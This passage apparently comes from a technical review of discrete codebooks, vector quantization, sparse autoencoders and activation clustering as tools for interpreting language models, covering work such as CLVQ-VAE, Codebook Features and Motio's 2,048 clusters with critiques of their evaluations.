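The replacement rule moved any code unused for 20 steps to a randomly chosen encoder output and left the other codes alone. Rerunning k-means replaced every code, and late in training the network could no longer adapt to the new ones. When the codebook was initialized with k-means, rerunning k-means led to more codes being used than using neither method, but accuracy was lower, so high code usage alone does not show that a codebook is good.

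Other remedies change the codebook. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) describes methods that pass all codes through a shared learned map, so that a gradient for one code moves the others too. Some designs round each coordinate to a few fixed values, so they have no learned codes that could die. Reducing the vectors' dimension can also help. In the *NSVQ* comparison, one VQGAN variant used 1.4% of its codes in 128 dimensions and all of them in 8.

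SAEs have a similar problem with dead elements. If an element is never among the $k$ largest, its weight is always zero, so the reconstruction error gives no gradient to its encoder row or its decoder vector. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of elements could die without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-element autoencoder, partly with an extra loss that trains dead elements to reconstruct the remaining error. SAEs have the advantages that the model is usually frozen, so its activations don't drift, and that each input updates $k$ elements instead of one. However, the SAE's encoder still changes during training, which can cause elements to die.

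### Frozen models and retrained models

One way to interpret a language model with a codebook is to freeze the model and train the codebook on its activations. If the activations go straight to the codebook, this is online k-means, with no drift and no need for a straight-through gradient. Both arise only if a trainable encoder sits between the model and the codebook. Either way, the codes describe the original model, which still uses any information the codes miss.

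*Codebook Features* instead inserts the codebook into the model and retrains the model to work through it. Later layers then depend on the codes, so replacing one code with another directly changes what the model does. But the retrained model may compute things differently from the original, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

### CLVQ-VAE: from one layer to another

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, take the frozen approach with CLVQ-VAE. This method passes the activations of a lower layer through a codebook of 400 codes to predict the activations of a higher layer. They aim to find the information that persists between the layers. They applied the method to BERT and RoBERTa from layer 8 to layer 12, and to the last few layers of LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, using film reviews, toxic comments and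 news articles.

The encoder mixes each activation with a learned transformation of it, and at least half of the result comes from the original activation. Garg and colleagues introduced this limit because codes went unused without it. They measure code use by perplexity, which is 400 if all 400 codes are used equally often and 1 if only one is used. On film reviews with RoBERTa, perplexity was 211 with the limit and 63 without. This fits the drift explanation, since the limit restricts how far the encoder can move the activations.

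During training, CLVQ-VAE does not always choose the nearest code. It finds the five nearest and picks code $j$ among them with probability

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(-\|u - c_j\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{five nearest}} \exp(-\|u - c_i\|_2^2/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is 1. A moving average then updates the chosen code. If the five squared distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the nearest code has a 64% chance and the farthest about 1%. The rule is meant to keep more codes in use, but it made little difference: perplexity was 207 when the model always took the nearest code and 211 with sampling. One possible reason is that squared distances between long vectors often differ by much more than 1. With a difference of 10 between the two nearest codes, the nearer one wins over 99.99% of the time.

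CLVQ-VAE also differs from the VQ-VAE in its decoder, a six-layer transformer with access to the unquantized encoder outputs. Accurate prediction of the higher layer therefore doesn't show that the codes carry the necessary information.

### Testing CLVQ-VAE against sparse autoencoders

Garg and colleagues compared CLVQ-VAE with hierarchical clustering into 400 groups, a VQ-VAE that reconstructs its own layer, and two SAEs, one within a layer and one across layers. The SAEs had tens of thousands of elements.

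Their main test removes a code from a sentence and measures how much a classifier suffers. They trained a small classifier on vectors that represent whole sentences, such as BERT's special classification token. For each sentence, they found the word that most influenced the model's prediction, took that word's code $c$, and removed its direction from the sentence vector $s$:

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot c}{\|c\|_2^2}\,c .$$

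For the SAEs, the researchers removed the directions of the ten most active elements. A larger drop in accuracy counts as a better result. CLVQ-VAE produced the lowest accuracy in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, clustering in 3, the single-layer VQ-VAE in 2, and each SAE in 1. CLVQ-VAE produced lower accuracy than the cross-layer SAE in 10 of the 12.

As a control, they also removed codes that belonged to other words. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in five of the settings:

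| Model and data | Nothing removed | Word's own code | Other codes in use | Ten directions of cross-layer SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8% | 5.9% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8% | 9.9% | 28.6% | 32.8% |
| BERT, film reviews | 82.5% | 53.1% | 77.6% | 46.6% |
| BERT, news | 74.6% | 64.9% | 73.7% | 33.4% |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 83.1% | 58.1% | 65.2% | 84.6% |

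The control suggests that the test favours codes over SAE elements. On news with RoBERTa, removing an unrelated code loses 44 points, compared with 63 for removing the right one. Codes are averages of encoder outputs, so they can all contain a component that the outputs share, and removing any code then removes part of that component. The codes in that setting do point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91. Before encoding, the SAEs subtract a learned offset that starts at the mean activation, so their directions don't need to include the shared component.

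The 5.9% on film reviews is also odd, because guessing between two answers would score about 50%. The altered vectors still determine the answer almost perfectly, but the classifier now gets it backwards. So the removal pushes sentences to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary instead of erasing their sentiment.

The SAE's poor results on LLaMA and Qwen may be partly due to how Garg and colleagues trained it. They also tried a TopK autoencoder with $k = 32$. It had almost no effect on LLaMA, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy on toxic comments from 84.8% to 70.9%, where the standard SAE had no effect.

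When Garg and colleagues trained the decoder without access to unquantized vectors, removing a code reduced accuracy less in 7 of 9 settings. With BERT on news data, accuracy after removal was 74.4%, almost the same as before. The codes were also more alike in 8 of the 9 settings.

Individual codes seem to combine a word with its context, as expected of a one-hot dictionary. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" got one code in a negative review and another in a positive one. Negative reviews contributed 91% of the words assigned to the first code, and positive reviews contributed 97% of those assigned to the second.

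Garg and colleagues also asked four language models to rate, from 1 to 3, how well each method's concepts explained a prediction. CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the cross-layer SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68. The standard deviations were almost 0.9, so CLVQ-VAE's lead over the SAE is small. In a study with 14 people and 19 film-review sentences, participants saw only a word cloud for a code or cluster and guessed the model's prediction. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with clustering, but the study did not include an SAE.

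## Language models retrained to pass through codebooks

A language model can learn to work with codebooks in every layer, though it usually predicts text somewhat worse. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted codebooks into trained models and then continued training all the weights together. They varied the number of active codes to measure how much performance drops when very few are active.

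### Choosing and adding codes

For an activation $x$ and codes $c_1, \dots, c_N$, the layer computes every cosine similarity and outputs the sum of the $k$ most similar codes:

$$\cos(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\|x\|_2\,\|c_i\|_2}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. There are no amplitudes. At $k = 1$ the rule selects codes as spherical k-means does, except that each code keeps its own length.

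Suppose the codes are $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and $k = 2$. For $x = (3,1)$ the cosines are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so the layer adds $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and outputs $(3,1)$. For $x = (6,2)$ the cosines are the same, so the layer outputs $(3,1)$ again and loses the difference in strength.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, point out that a codebook, unlike an SAE, uses the same vectors to select codes and to build the output, and has no offsets. If an activation is the sum of four perpendicular unit features, a code for one of them has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the activation, a code for two has 0.71, and a code for all four has 1. Codes for combinations are therefore selected over codes for single features whenever the codebook contains them. In an SAE, a shorter encoder row or a lower offset for the combined element could prevent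 this.

In a transformer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block then processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues gave each head its own codebook, which acts on the head's output just before it is projected into the stream. An MLP codebook acts on the block's output just before it joins the stream, and no codebook acts on the stream itself.

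The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat{x}, \mathrm{sg}(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss, and the mean squared error (MSE) serves the same purpose as the VQ-VAE's codebook loss. Without this second term, the codes could grow very long during training, because cosine similarity ignores length. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps the term from damaging the model by changing its activations. The straight-through estimator passes the next-token gradient around the selection step. Initializing the codes at k-means centroids did not help, unlike in the image classifier of the previous section.

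### A task with a hundred states

Tamkin and colleagues first tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. The model receives each state as two separate digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict well, it has to infer the current state and which ten can follow.

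The model had four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. Since the next state is random, even a perfect model has an average loss of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10 \approx 1.15$ per digit. State accuracy is the share of transitions in the model's generated sequences that the machine allows.

| Codebooks on | $k$ | Codes per codebook | Loss | State accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
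| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.18 | 96.4% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

Using one code per head barely lowers accuracy as long as the MLP blocks remain continuous. With codebooks on both the heads and the MLP blocks, a third of the transitions are wrong at $k = 1$, and accuracy recovers as $k$ rises. Codebook size also varies, but it cannot explain the whole recovery. Accuracy improved from $k = 1$ to $k = 4$ even though the codebooks were five times smaller, and the last two rows have codebooks of the same size. Only between $k = 4$ and $k = 16$ could the change in codebook size have contributed to the gain. By $k = 128$ the description is no longer sparse, since an MLP codebook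 has as many active codes as the activation has dimensions.

Next-token accuracy does not reflect most of the damage. It fell only from 46.4% to 45.3% in the worst case, because the machine's randomness limits how often any model can guess the next digit correctly.

### Why one code per codebook is not one-hot

Even at $k = 1$, a single label does not describe the state of the network. In this model the heads and the MLP block of a layer work in parallel, and the residual stream $r$ adds up their codes:

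$$r_{\text{next}} = r + \sum_{h=1}^{4} W_h\, c^{(h)} + c^{(\mathrm{MLP})},$$

where $c^{(h)}$ is the code chosen for head $h$ and $W_h$ projects it into the stream. Each layer thus adds five codes from five different codebooks. After four layers, the stream holds 20 codes plus the vector for the current token. With codebooks on attention only, it also holds the continuous outputs of four MLP blocks.

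After training, the second layer used between 293 and 657 codes in each head and 1,027 in the MLP block. These could form about 33 trillion combinations, although the data would produce only some of them. The 63.7% result therefore comes from a model that adds up many one-hot codes, which restricts it much less than a single one-hot code for the whole residual stream would.

Only about 7% of the 200,000 codes in the 20 codebooks were active on the test data, and the first MLP codebook used just 11, roughly one per digit. But starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training even if they end up unused.

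### Codes for states

The codes that remained in use often had a clear meaning. In the MLP codebooks of the last three layers, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for the second digit of a particular state. One fired on the 0 in state 40 but not on zeros elsewhere. Other codes fired on a particular digit following a particular state, and the machine allows 686 such combinations. The number of labels needed matters when comparing one-hot codes with sums. States are mutually exclusive, so a single label suits them and 100 codes are enough, but labeling each state together with the digit that follows it takes 686 codes.

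The researchers then treated each state code as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations on which the state was present. They compared it with the most precise neuron, setting the neuron's threshold so that it caught the same share of the state's occurrences as the code. The codes averaged 97.1% precision and the neurons 70.5%.

Individual neurons are a weak baseline here because the network may spread a state over many of them. Tamkin and colleagues did not test an SAE or a simple linear classifier, either of which would have been a stronger baseline. The result shows that the codebook separated features that individual neurons mix, but SAEs are also meant to separate such features.

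The codes became less pure in later layers, where several states often shared one. The last MLP codebook had only 247 codes in use, too few for each of the 686 combinations to have its own. States that shared a code tended to have much more similar next-digit probabilities than random pairs of states, so the codes may have shifted from identifying the current state to indicating what comes next. Bricken and colleagues' argument that next-token loss can favour units with several meanings applies directly to these codes, because that loss helps train them.

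### Swapping one state for another

To test whether the model uses the state codes, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for the current state with the code for a different one and let the model continue. They compared its next-digit probabilities with those for the new state using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Across 500 random cases, swapping the codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions almost entirely to the new state. The match was nearly exact for the codes that combine a state with a digit.

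This is much stronger evidence than the precision scores, since a code can track a state without affecting the output. But swapping the code in only one MLP layer, or in all the attention layers, had a far smaller effect. The model stores the state in several MLP codebooks at once, so changing the stored state requires changing several codes together.

### A 410-million-parameter model

Tamkin and colleagues also retrained Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 1,024-dimensional activations, on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-103 dataset. For comparison, they trained the original model and a 160-million-parameter one, both without codebooks, on the same articles.

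| Model and codebooks | Active codes per layer | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, none | – | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 8$ | 128 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 64$ | 1,024 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, MLP, $k = 100$ | 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, MLP in 16 groups, $k = 64$ each | 1,024 | 2.57 | 48.5% |
| 160M, none | – | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With eight codes per head, the model predicts about as well as one less than half its size. That is a substantial loss, but surprisingly small for such a narrow bottleneck. Each head's choice of 8 codes from 10,000 carries 91 bits, so the 16 heads together pass on 1,456 bits per token. The full vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits, about 11 times as many. In a summary of the work, Tamkin and colleagues describe the reduction as more than a hundredfold, which compares the full vector with the output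 of a single head. The MLP blocks in this model have no bottleneck.

The grouped version splits the MLP output into 16 pieces of 64 numbers and gives each piece its own codebook, an idea borrowed from product quantization. Loss fell from 3.03 to 2.57, but grouping may explain only part of the improvement. The grouped model also used a learning rate ten times higher for its codes, which by itself raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, out of a total gain of 6. The grouped model is also hardly sparse, because 64 codes are active for every 64 numbers.

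Codebooks hurt performance less in a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. After the same extra training, the loss was 1.57 without codebooks, 1.57 with an MLP codebook at $k = 100$, and 1.66 with attention codebooks at $k = 8$. The original model had a loss of 1.82 before the extra training, so comparing against it would have made the codebooks look like an improvement.

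Codebooks also make a model slower and larger. With attention codebooks, the 410M model generated text 69% more slowly, or 51% more slowly when a fast search library was used to find the most similar codes. Each of the 384 heads has 10,000 codes of 64 numbers, so the codebooks add about 246 million parameters to the model's 410 million.

### What the codes in these models respond to

Many codes in the language models had recognisable triggers. On Wikipedia text, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, units of area and names starting with B. The story model had codes for fire, negative emotions and fighting. Codes did not always activate on the most relevant word. The fighting code, for example, could activate on "the" but not on the neighbouring "quarrel", perhaps because the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through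 attention.

The researchers again compared codes with neurons, this time as detectors of simple text patterns, and the codes' average precision was over 30% higher. The choice of patterns may have favored the codes, because the researchers first picked codes that looked interpretable and then wrote a pattern to match each one. However, they searched every neuron in the network for the best competitor, which offsets some of this advantage.

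It is unclear how typical the readable codes are. In the one-layer model, most codes had an understandable meaning, but in the larger model many did not. Stanford AI Lab reports the same in a summary. Tamkin and colleagues suggest trying larger codebooks, or looking for groups of codes that fire together and might jointly represent one feature. If codes do represent features in groups, that would weaken their main attraction, which is that one can interpret each code alone.

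### Retrained and frozen weights

The retraining accounts for much of the success. Tamkin and colleagues repeated the attention-codebook experiments but froze the model's weights and trained only the codes. The table gives state accuracy for the artificial machine and next-token accuracy for the two language models.

| Training | TinyStories | State machine | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 59.3% | 96.8% | 50.5% |
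| Codes and model, from a pretrained model | 57.9% | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Codes and model, from random weights | 55.7% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Codes only, next-token loss | 47.1% | 58.5% | 31.2% |
| Codes only, reconstruction loss | 51.7% | 43.4% | 28.4% |

(The paper reports both 46.2% and the 46.7% listed above for the same model.) On Wikipedia text, codebooks lower performance by about 4 points if the model is trained to use them and by about 19 to 22 if it isn't. So training changed the model until eight codes per head were nearly enough, and the original model's activations were not close to sums of eight codes.

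The frozen results probably understate what frozen codebooks can do. On TinyStories, codes trained on reconstruction gave better predictions than codes trained on the prediction loss, which suggests the latter training went badly. Tamkin and colleagues say they did not tune each variant thoroughly.

SAEs also do great damage when many are in place at once, so the drop is not unique to discrete codes. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted SAEs with 50 active elements into several layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The loss was 3.55 with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. They then kept the SAEs fixed and trained small additions to the model's weights, which lowered the two losses to 2.45 and 2.78. With a single SAE, on models of up to 27 billion parameters, the same method removed 30–55% of the extra loss. The frozen WikiText model had 384 codebooks,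 so errors could build up over far more steps. Comparing discrete codes with SAEs would require putting one of each in the same place in the same frozen model.

Chen and colleagues train the adapted model to reproduce the original model's predicted probabilities, whereas *Codebook Features* trains only for good predictions and accurate codes. Its loss doesn't reward staying close to the original model, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network.

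Even the neat state codes may not appear in an ordinary model. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) leaves a trained transformer unchanged and tests whether a small set of discrete states describes its behaviour on data with known random dynamics. It cites earlier work in which recurrent networks reproduced random jumps between discrete states by continuous means, so a model can follow a discrete process without having a discrete code for each state. Adding an SAE did not help the method recover the transitions.

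### Steering by topic

A simple way to change what a codebook model writes is to activate the code for the desired topic. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fired on more than half the tokens of a text and picked out by hand those that seemed to follow a topic. They activated these codes at every token of the prompt and the generated text. In the gentler version, they replaced the least similar of a head's eight codes with the topic code. In the stronger version, they replaced all eight with copies of the topic code.

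The table shows how often the generated texts mentioned the topic, with the number of topic codes in brackets.

| Topic | Unsteered | One code replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wikipedia model** | | | |
| Video game | 2.5% | 55% (18) | 75% (4) |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% (18) | 95% (8) |
| Film | 27.5% | 42.5% (12) | 90% (5) |
| Song | 20% | 32.5% (17) | 85% (11) |
| **Story model** | | | |
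| Dragon | 2.5% | 65% (8) | – |
| Slide | 2.5% | 95% (12) | – |
| Friend | 42.5% | 75% (9) | – |
| Flower | 0% | 90% (8) | – |
| Fire | 2.5% | 100% (16) | – |
| Baby | 0% | 90% (15) | – |
| Princess | 40% | 87.5% (14) | – |

Most of these effects are large. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 texts per condition. If so, the rise for songs in the gentler version is from 8 texts to 13, which could easily be chance, but the rise to 85% is too large to be chance.

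Tamkin and colleagues scored the texts with a crude keyword match. They counted a text as about football if it contained a word such as "goal", "player" or "league", and as about video games if it contained "game". The model often introduced the topic where it fitted grammatically, but the steered stories were often incoherent, and they did not measure how much quality suffered. They also did not compare the method with SAE features, adding a steering vector or asking for the topic in the prompt. The conference version, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds steering of pronoun gender.

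The stronger version also indirectly reintroduces amplitudes. Eight copies of a code $c$ add up to $8c$, the same as giving one code an amplitude of 8 and removing everything else the head would have passed on. Tamkin and colleagues see it as an advantage of codes that a user need not search for the right strength, but on Wikipedia text the effect depended heavily on strength.

### Points and directions

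Tamkin and colleagues compare their approach with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as a choice between features as points and features as directions. An SAE element can be active to any degree, and they see several problems with this. If a feature has a strength of 0.52, it is unclear whether it is present, or whether a higher number would mean more of it or more confidence. One direction can also hold several features. A later layer that computes

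$$\mathrm{softmax}(x,\; 2x - 1,\; 5x - 7)$$

from a single strength $x$ gives the largest output to the first entry when $x < 1$, to the second when $x$ is between 1 and 2, and to the third above 2. It thereby reads three separate categories from one direction. Finally, early SAEs with a sparsity penalty could leave many weights small but not zero, and these might carry information that nobody looks at. TopK autoencoders have since dealt with that last problem for the elements outside the top $k$, but the active ones still have amplitudes.

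A code is either on or off, which avoids these ambiguities but leaves others. The network could use combinations of codes for one feature or one code for several features, as it did when states merged. Codes also struggle to represent degrees, such as how positive a review is. Tamkin and colleagues reply that a network can use separate codes for different degrees, or activate more codes nearby. The first option has the same drawback as giving k-means a centroid for every shade of red.

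Quirke and colleagues tested the effect of amplitudes by removing them from SAEs and similar networks while keeping the language model frozen. Their method sets every positive weight to 1 after TopK selects its elements. Most of their results are on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 and use skip-transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

Without amplitudes, the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more. On an automated interpretability test, the average element scored at least as well as before. In three of the four layers tested, the on-off elements were also more useful for classifying text using only a few at a time. These results support Tamkin and colleagues' argument for codes.

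But the on-off version also had elements that fired extremely often and had no recognisable meaning. In one layer, the most common element was active on over half of all tokens, while no element in the version with amplitudes was active on more than 10%. When Quirke and colleagues weighted elements by how often they fired, the version with amplitudes scored slightly better. They suspect that information formerly held in weak activations had moved into these very common elements. Tamkin and colleagues also found a few codes that fired extremely often in a $k = 1$ story model, but did not report whether they were interpretable. An unweighted average over codes can therefore look good even if a few uninterpretable codes account for much of the network's activity.

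### Later models with built-in bottlenecks

*Codebook Features* left open how a built-in bottleneck compares with an SAE trained afterwards. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained models of 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch with a sparse bottleneck before every MLP block, and compared them with ordinary models of nearly equal loss to which they added SAEs. The built-in features did at least as well as the SAE features when a classifier could use only a few features. They also did better on steering and precise interventions, and showed less feature absorption, a failure in which a specific element takes over part of a general one.

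The design is closer to an SAE than to a one-hot code, because many elements are active and each has an amplitude. The result is therefore evidence for building sparsity into a model, not for using a single label. It also gives some support to the worry that one direction can have several meanings. Amplitudes can be negative, and the positive and negative sides of an element usually stood for unrelated concepts, so Mack and colleagues had to count them as two features.

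Mack and colleagues estimate that their larger model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary one of similar ability. Another approach sets most of a model's weights, rather than its activations, to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that such models need circuits about 16 times smaller for simple tasks, but Mack and colleagues say they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train as ordinary models.

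*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) criticises codebooks because they slow the model down and because the evidence for their interpretability is mostly qualitative. Its alternative limits how many units can be active during training and removes the limit afterwards, so the finished model has a standard architecture. In a model with about 3 million parameters, this made circuits smaller and individual neurons more specialised, and so easier to interpret, even though overall activity became less sparse.

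Discrete codes have also been hard to interpret outside language models. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (Eaton, Balloch and colleagues, 2024) studied codebooks in agents that learn to play Crafter, a game-like environment. The codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique to one concept and did little to separate concepts from each other. Those agents differ greatly from language models, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a code has a clear meaning just because it is discrete.

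Mack and colleagues fix their models' dictionary before training. A formula turns each element's number into a direction, written as a pattern of plus and minus signs and chosen so that any two directions are nearly perpendicular. These directions had no meaning before training, but the network learned to use them, and interpretable features formed along them. A network trained through a bottleneck can evidently fit its features to whatever dictionary it has, so interpretable codes in a retrained model are weak evidence that the original model had the same features.

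## Whether people and language models can interpret clusters and codes

People and language models can usually name something that the members of an activation cluster have in common. This doesn't show that the cluster has a single meaning, or that it is easier to interpret than an SAE element. Researchers have been interpreting clusters of hidden states since the 1980s, and the early work ran into some of the same problems as the recent comparisons.

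### Nouns and verbs in a recurrent network

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences of two or three words. Such a network reads one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. Each of the 29 words had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "cat" and "mouse" as similar. After training, Elman averaged the network's state for each word over all its contexts and arranged the averages in a tree by similarity. The tree separated verbs from nouns, then divided the verbs by whether they take a direct object and the nouns into animate and inanimate. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had already clustered the states of such a network and found that they encoded the path it had taken through an artificial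 grammar.

A colleague warned Elman that averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. A state depends on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their average states would be similar anyway. Elman also clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states. This gave the same tree, with every occurrence of a word on that word's own branch. Most occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence formed one group, and most of those at the end formed another.

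This check probably doesn't remove the problem, because a branch that holds every occurrence of a word still pools that word's contexts. In another of Elman's experiments, a new word, "zog", replaced "man" in the sentences after training. It took the place of "man" in the tree although the network had never been trained on it, so its position must have come from the words around it. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports similar results from many ways of clustering such states, and these results appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. A sensible-looking cluster can therefore reflect regularities in the text that even an untrained network would pass on. Clustering the states of an untrained network would test this directly.

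### Latent concepts in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, sorted about 210,000 word activations from BERT's last layer into 1,000 clusters. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least squared error. Three annotators looked at 279 of the clusters, with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. The standard was loose, since any shared property of meaning, grammar or spelling counted. The annotators agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

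Many of the clusters needed more than one label. One contained hyphenated adjectives, and another contained superlatives ending in "-est". To explain the labelling scheme, Dalvi and colleagues describe a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of a sentence, which would get four labels, for country, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. Two other clusters held decimal numbers, but one had percentages and the other amounts of money. One would expect such combinations of properties when each activation is assigned to only one cluster. The similarity between the two number clusters is visible only in the tree, where they are siblings.

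Dalvi and colleagues found that assigning new words to the cluster with the nearest centroid was inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes. A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75% on held-out examples. K-means avoids this problem because it defines its clusters by the nearest centroid, but its flat boundaries might split an irregular group that hierarchical clustering keeps whole.

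In practice, k-means seems to work at least as well as hierarchical clustering. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) made 600 clusters with each method on the same data. At least 95% of the words had the same part of speech in 60% of the k-means clusters, compared with 48% of the hierarchical ones. These figures come from a BERT model that they had fine-tuned to tag parts of speech, which pushes its last layers towards those categories. They also applied k-means to Llama-2-7B, so clustering the activations of a large language model was not new in 2026.

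Language models now do much of the labelling. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT for this in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) compared a language model's labels for 500 k-means clusters with those of computer science students, and found that the model's labels were often more consistent and more expressive.

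### Motio's 2,048 clusters

The Qwen clusters in earlier sections come from Motio, a 2026 project named after its interface for browsing them. Its author knew of no earlier attempt to find a large language model's features by clustering. The author ran web text, code and other documents through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and saved the layer-20 activation of every token except the first in each document, which gave nearly 25 million activations. The author then subtracted the mean, scaled each activation to length 1 and took a random million for training.

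The author first used k-means to divide the million activations into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two five times to reach 2,048. Each level of the tree is therefore its own dictionary. Splitting this way takes much less computation than fitting 2,048 centroids at once, but each split uses only the activations in its parent cluster, so a bad early division affects every cluster below it. Finally, the author assigned every activation to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

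Many of the 64 coarse clusters are easy to name, such as those for verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The verb cluster split less neatly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides of the first split. A person may therefore be able to say what a cluster means but not what its two halves mean.

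The separate clusters for "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence all come from one of the 64 coarse clusters. Each mixes the word's identity with its use. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives a similar example from hierarchical clustering, where different clusters captured different facets of the word "trump". But the three uses of "in" can overlap. In "In patients with diabetes, ...", the first word both starts a sentence and appears in medical text. K-means assigns it to only one of those two clusters, so the other is missing an example that fits its description.

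A cluster can thus be easy to interpret and still be a poor detector of the property it is named after. Someone looking for all medical text would need the medical cluster for "in", any medical clusters for "by" and "the", and a way to know that these clusters belong together.

### Telling a cluster from a random mixture

Motio measured readability by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare two sets of 20 text snippets. In each snippet, one token was marked, with up to 25 tokens of context on either side. One set contained the 20 members of a single cluster that were closest to its centroid. The decoy set had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini had to say which set came from the single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time. Motio ran 500 such trials for each level of the tree, and another 500 for the elements of an SAE trained on the same layer. In the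 SAE trials, the 20 snippets on which an element was most active replaced the set from a single cluster.

The judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE elements. Sampling error on this difference is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the 18-point gap. The judge was almost as accurate with 64 clusters as with 2,048, which is surprising because an SAE with 65,536 elements should have much narrower concepts than a dictionary of 64 clusters.

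A cluster can pass this test even if it has more than one meaning. Suppose half of a cluster's central members are the word "in" and half are drug codes. The real set would contain about ten of each, and the decoy set would contain 20 unrelated tokens, so a judge could easily pick the real set. A dictionary that gave every word its own label, without using the network, should also score close to 100%, because 20 copies of one word are easy to tell from 20 different words.

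The test may also favour one-hot codes because they bundle features. Members of "'in' in medical text" share a word and a subject, and the judge needs to notice only one of them. An SAE element for medical text could be active on "in", "the" and "dose", so the judge would have to find the common subject in the surrounding words. This would make the element harder to recognise, though no less meaningful.

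In a stricter test, the judge must tell clusters apart. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes such a test for 64 clusters of text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a description of each cluster after seeing texts near its centroid and, for contrast, texts from neighbouring clusters. Given new texts and all 64 descriptions, it then chose the right description 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% expected from guessing. Whole texts differ from single tokens, so Motio's clusters could do better or worse, but a score of 97% against random mixtures leaves room for a lot of confusion between neighbouring clusters.

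### Matching how typical the examples are

Motio identifies a problem with the comparison. With 10.32 million activations and 64 clusters, the average cluster has about 161,000 members, so the 20 examples are the closest 0.01%. For the SAE, Motio divides 2.55 million activations by 65,536 elements to get 39 candidates each, so the top 20 are about half of them. The judge therefore saw only the most typical members of each cluster, but for the SAE elements it also saw weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

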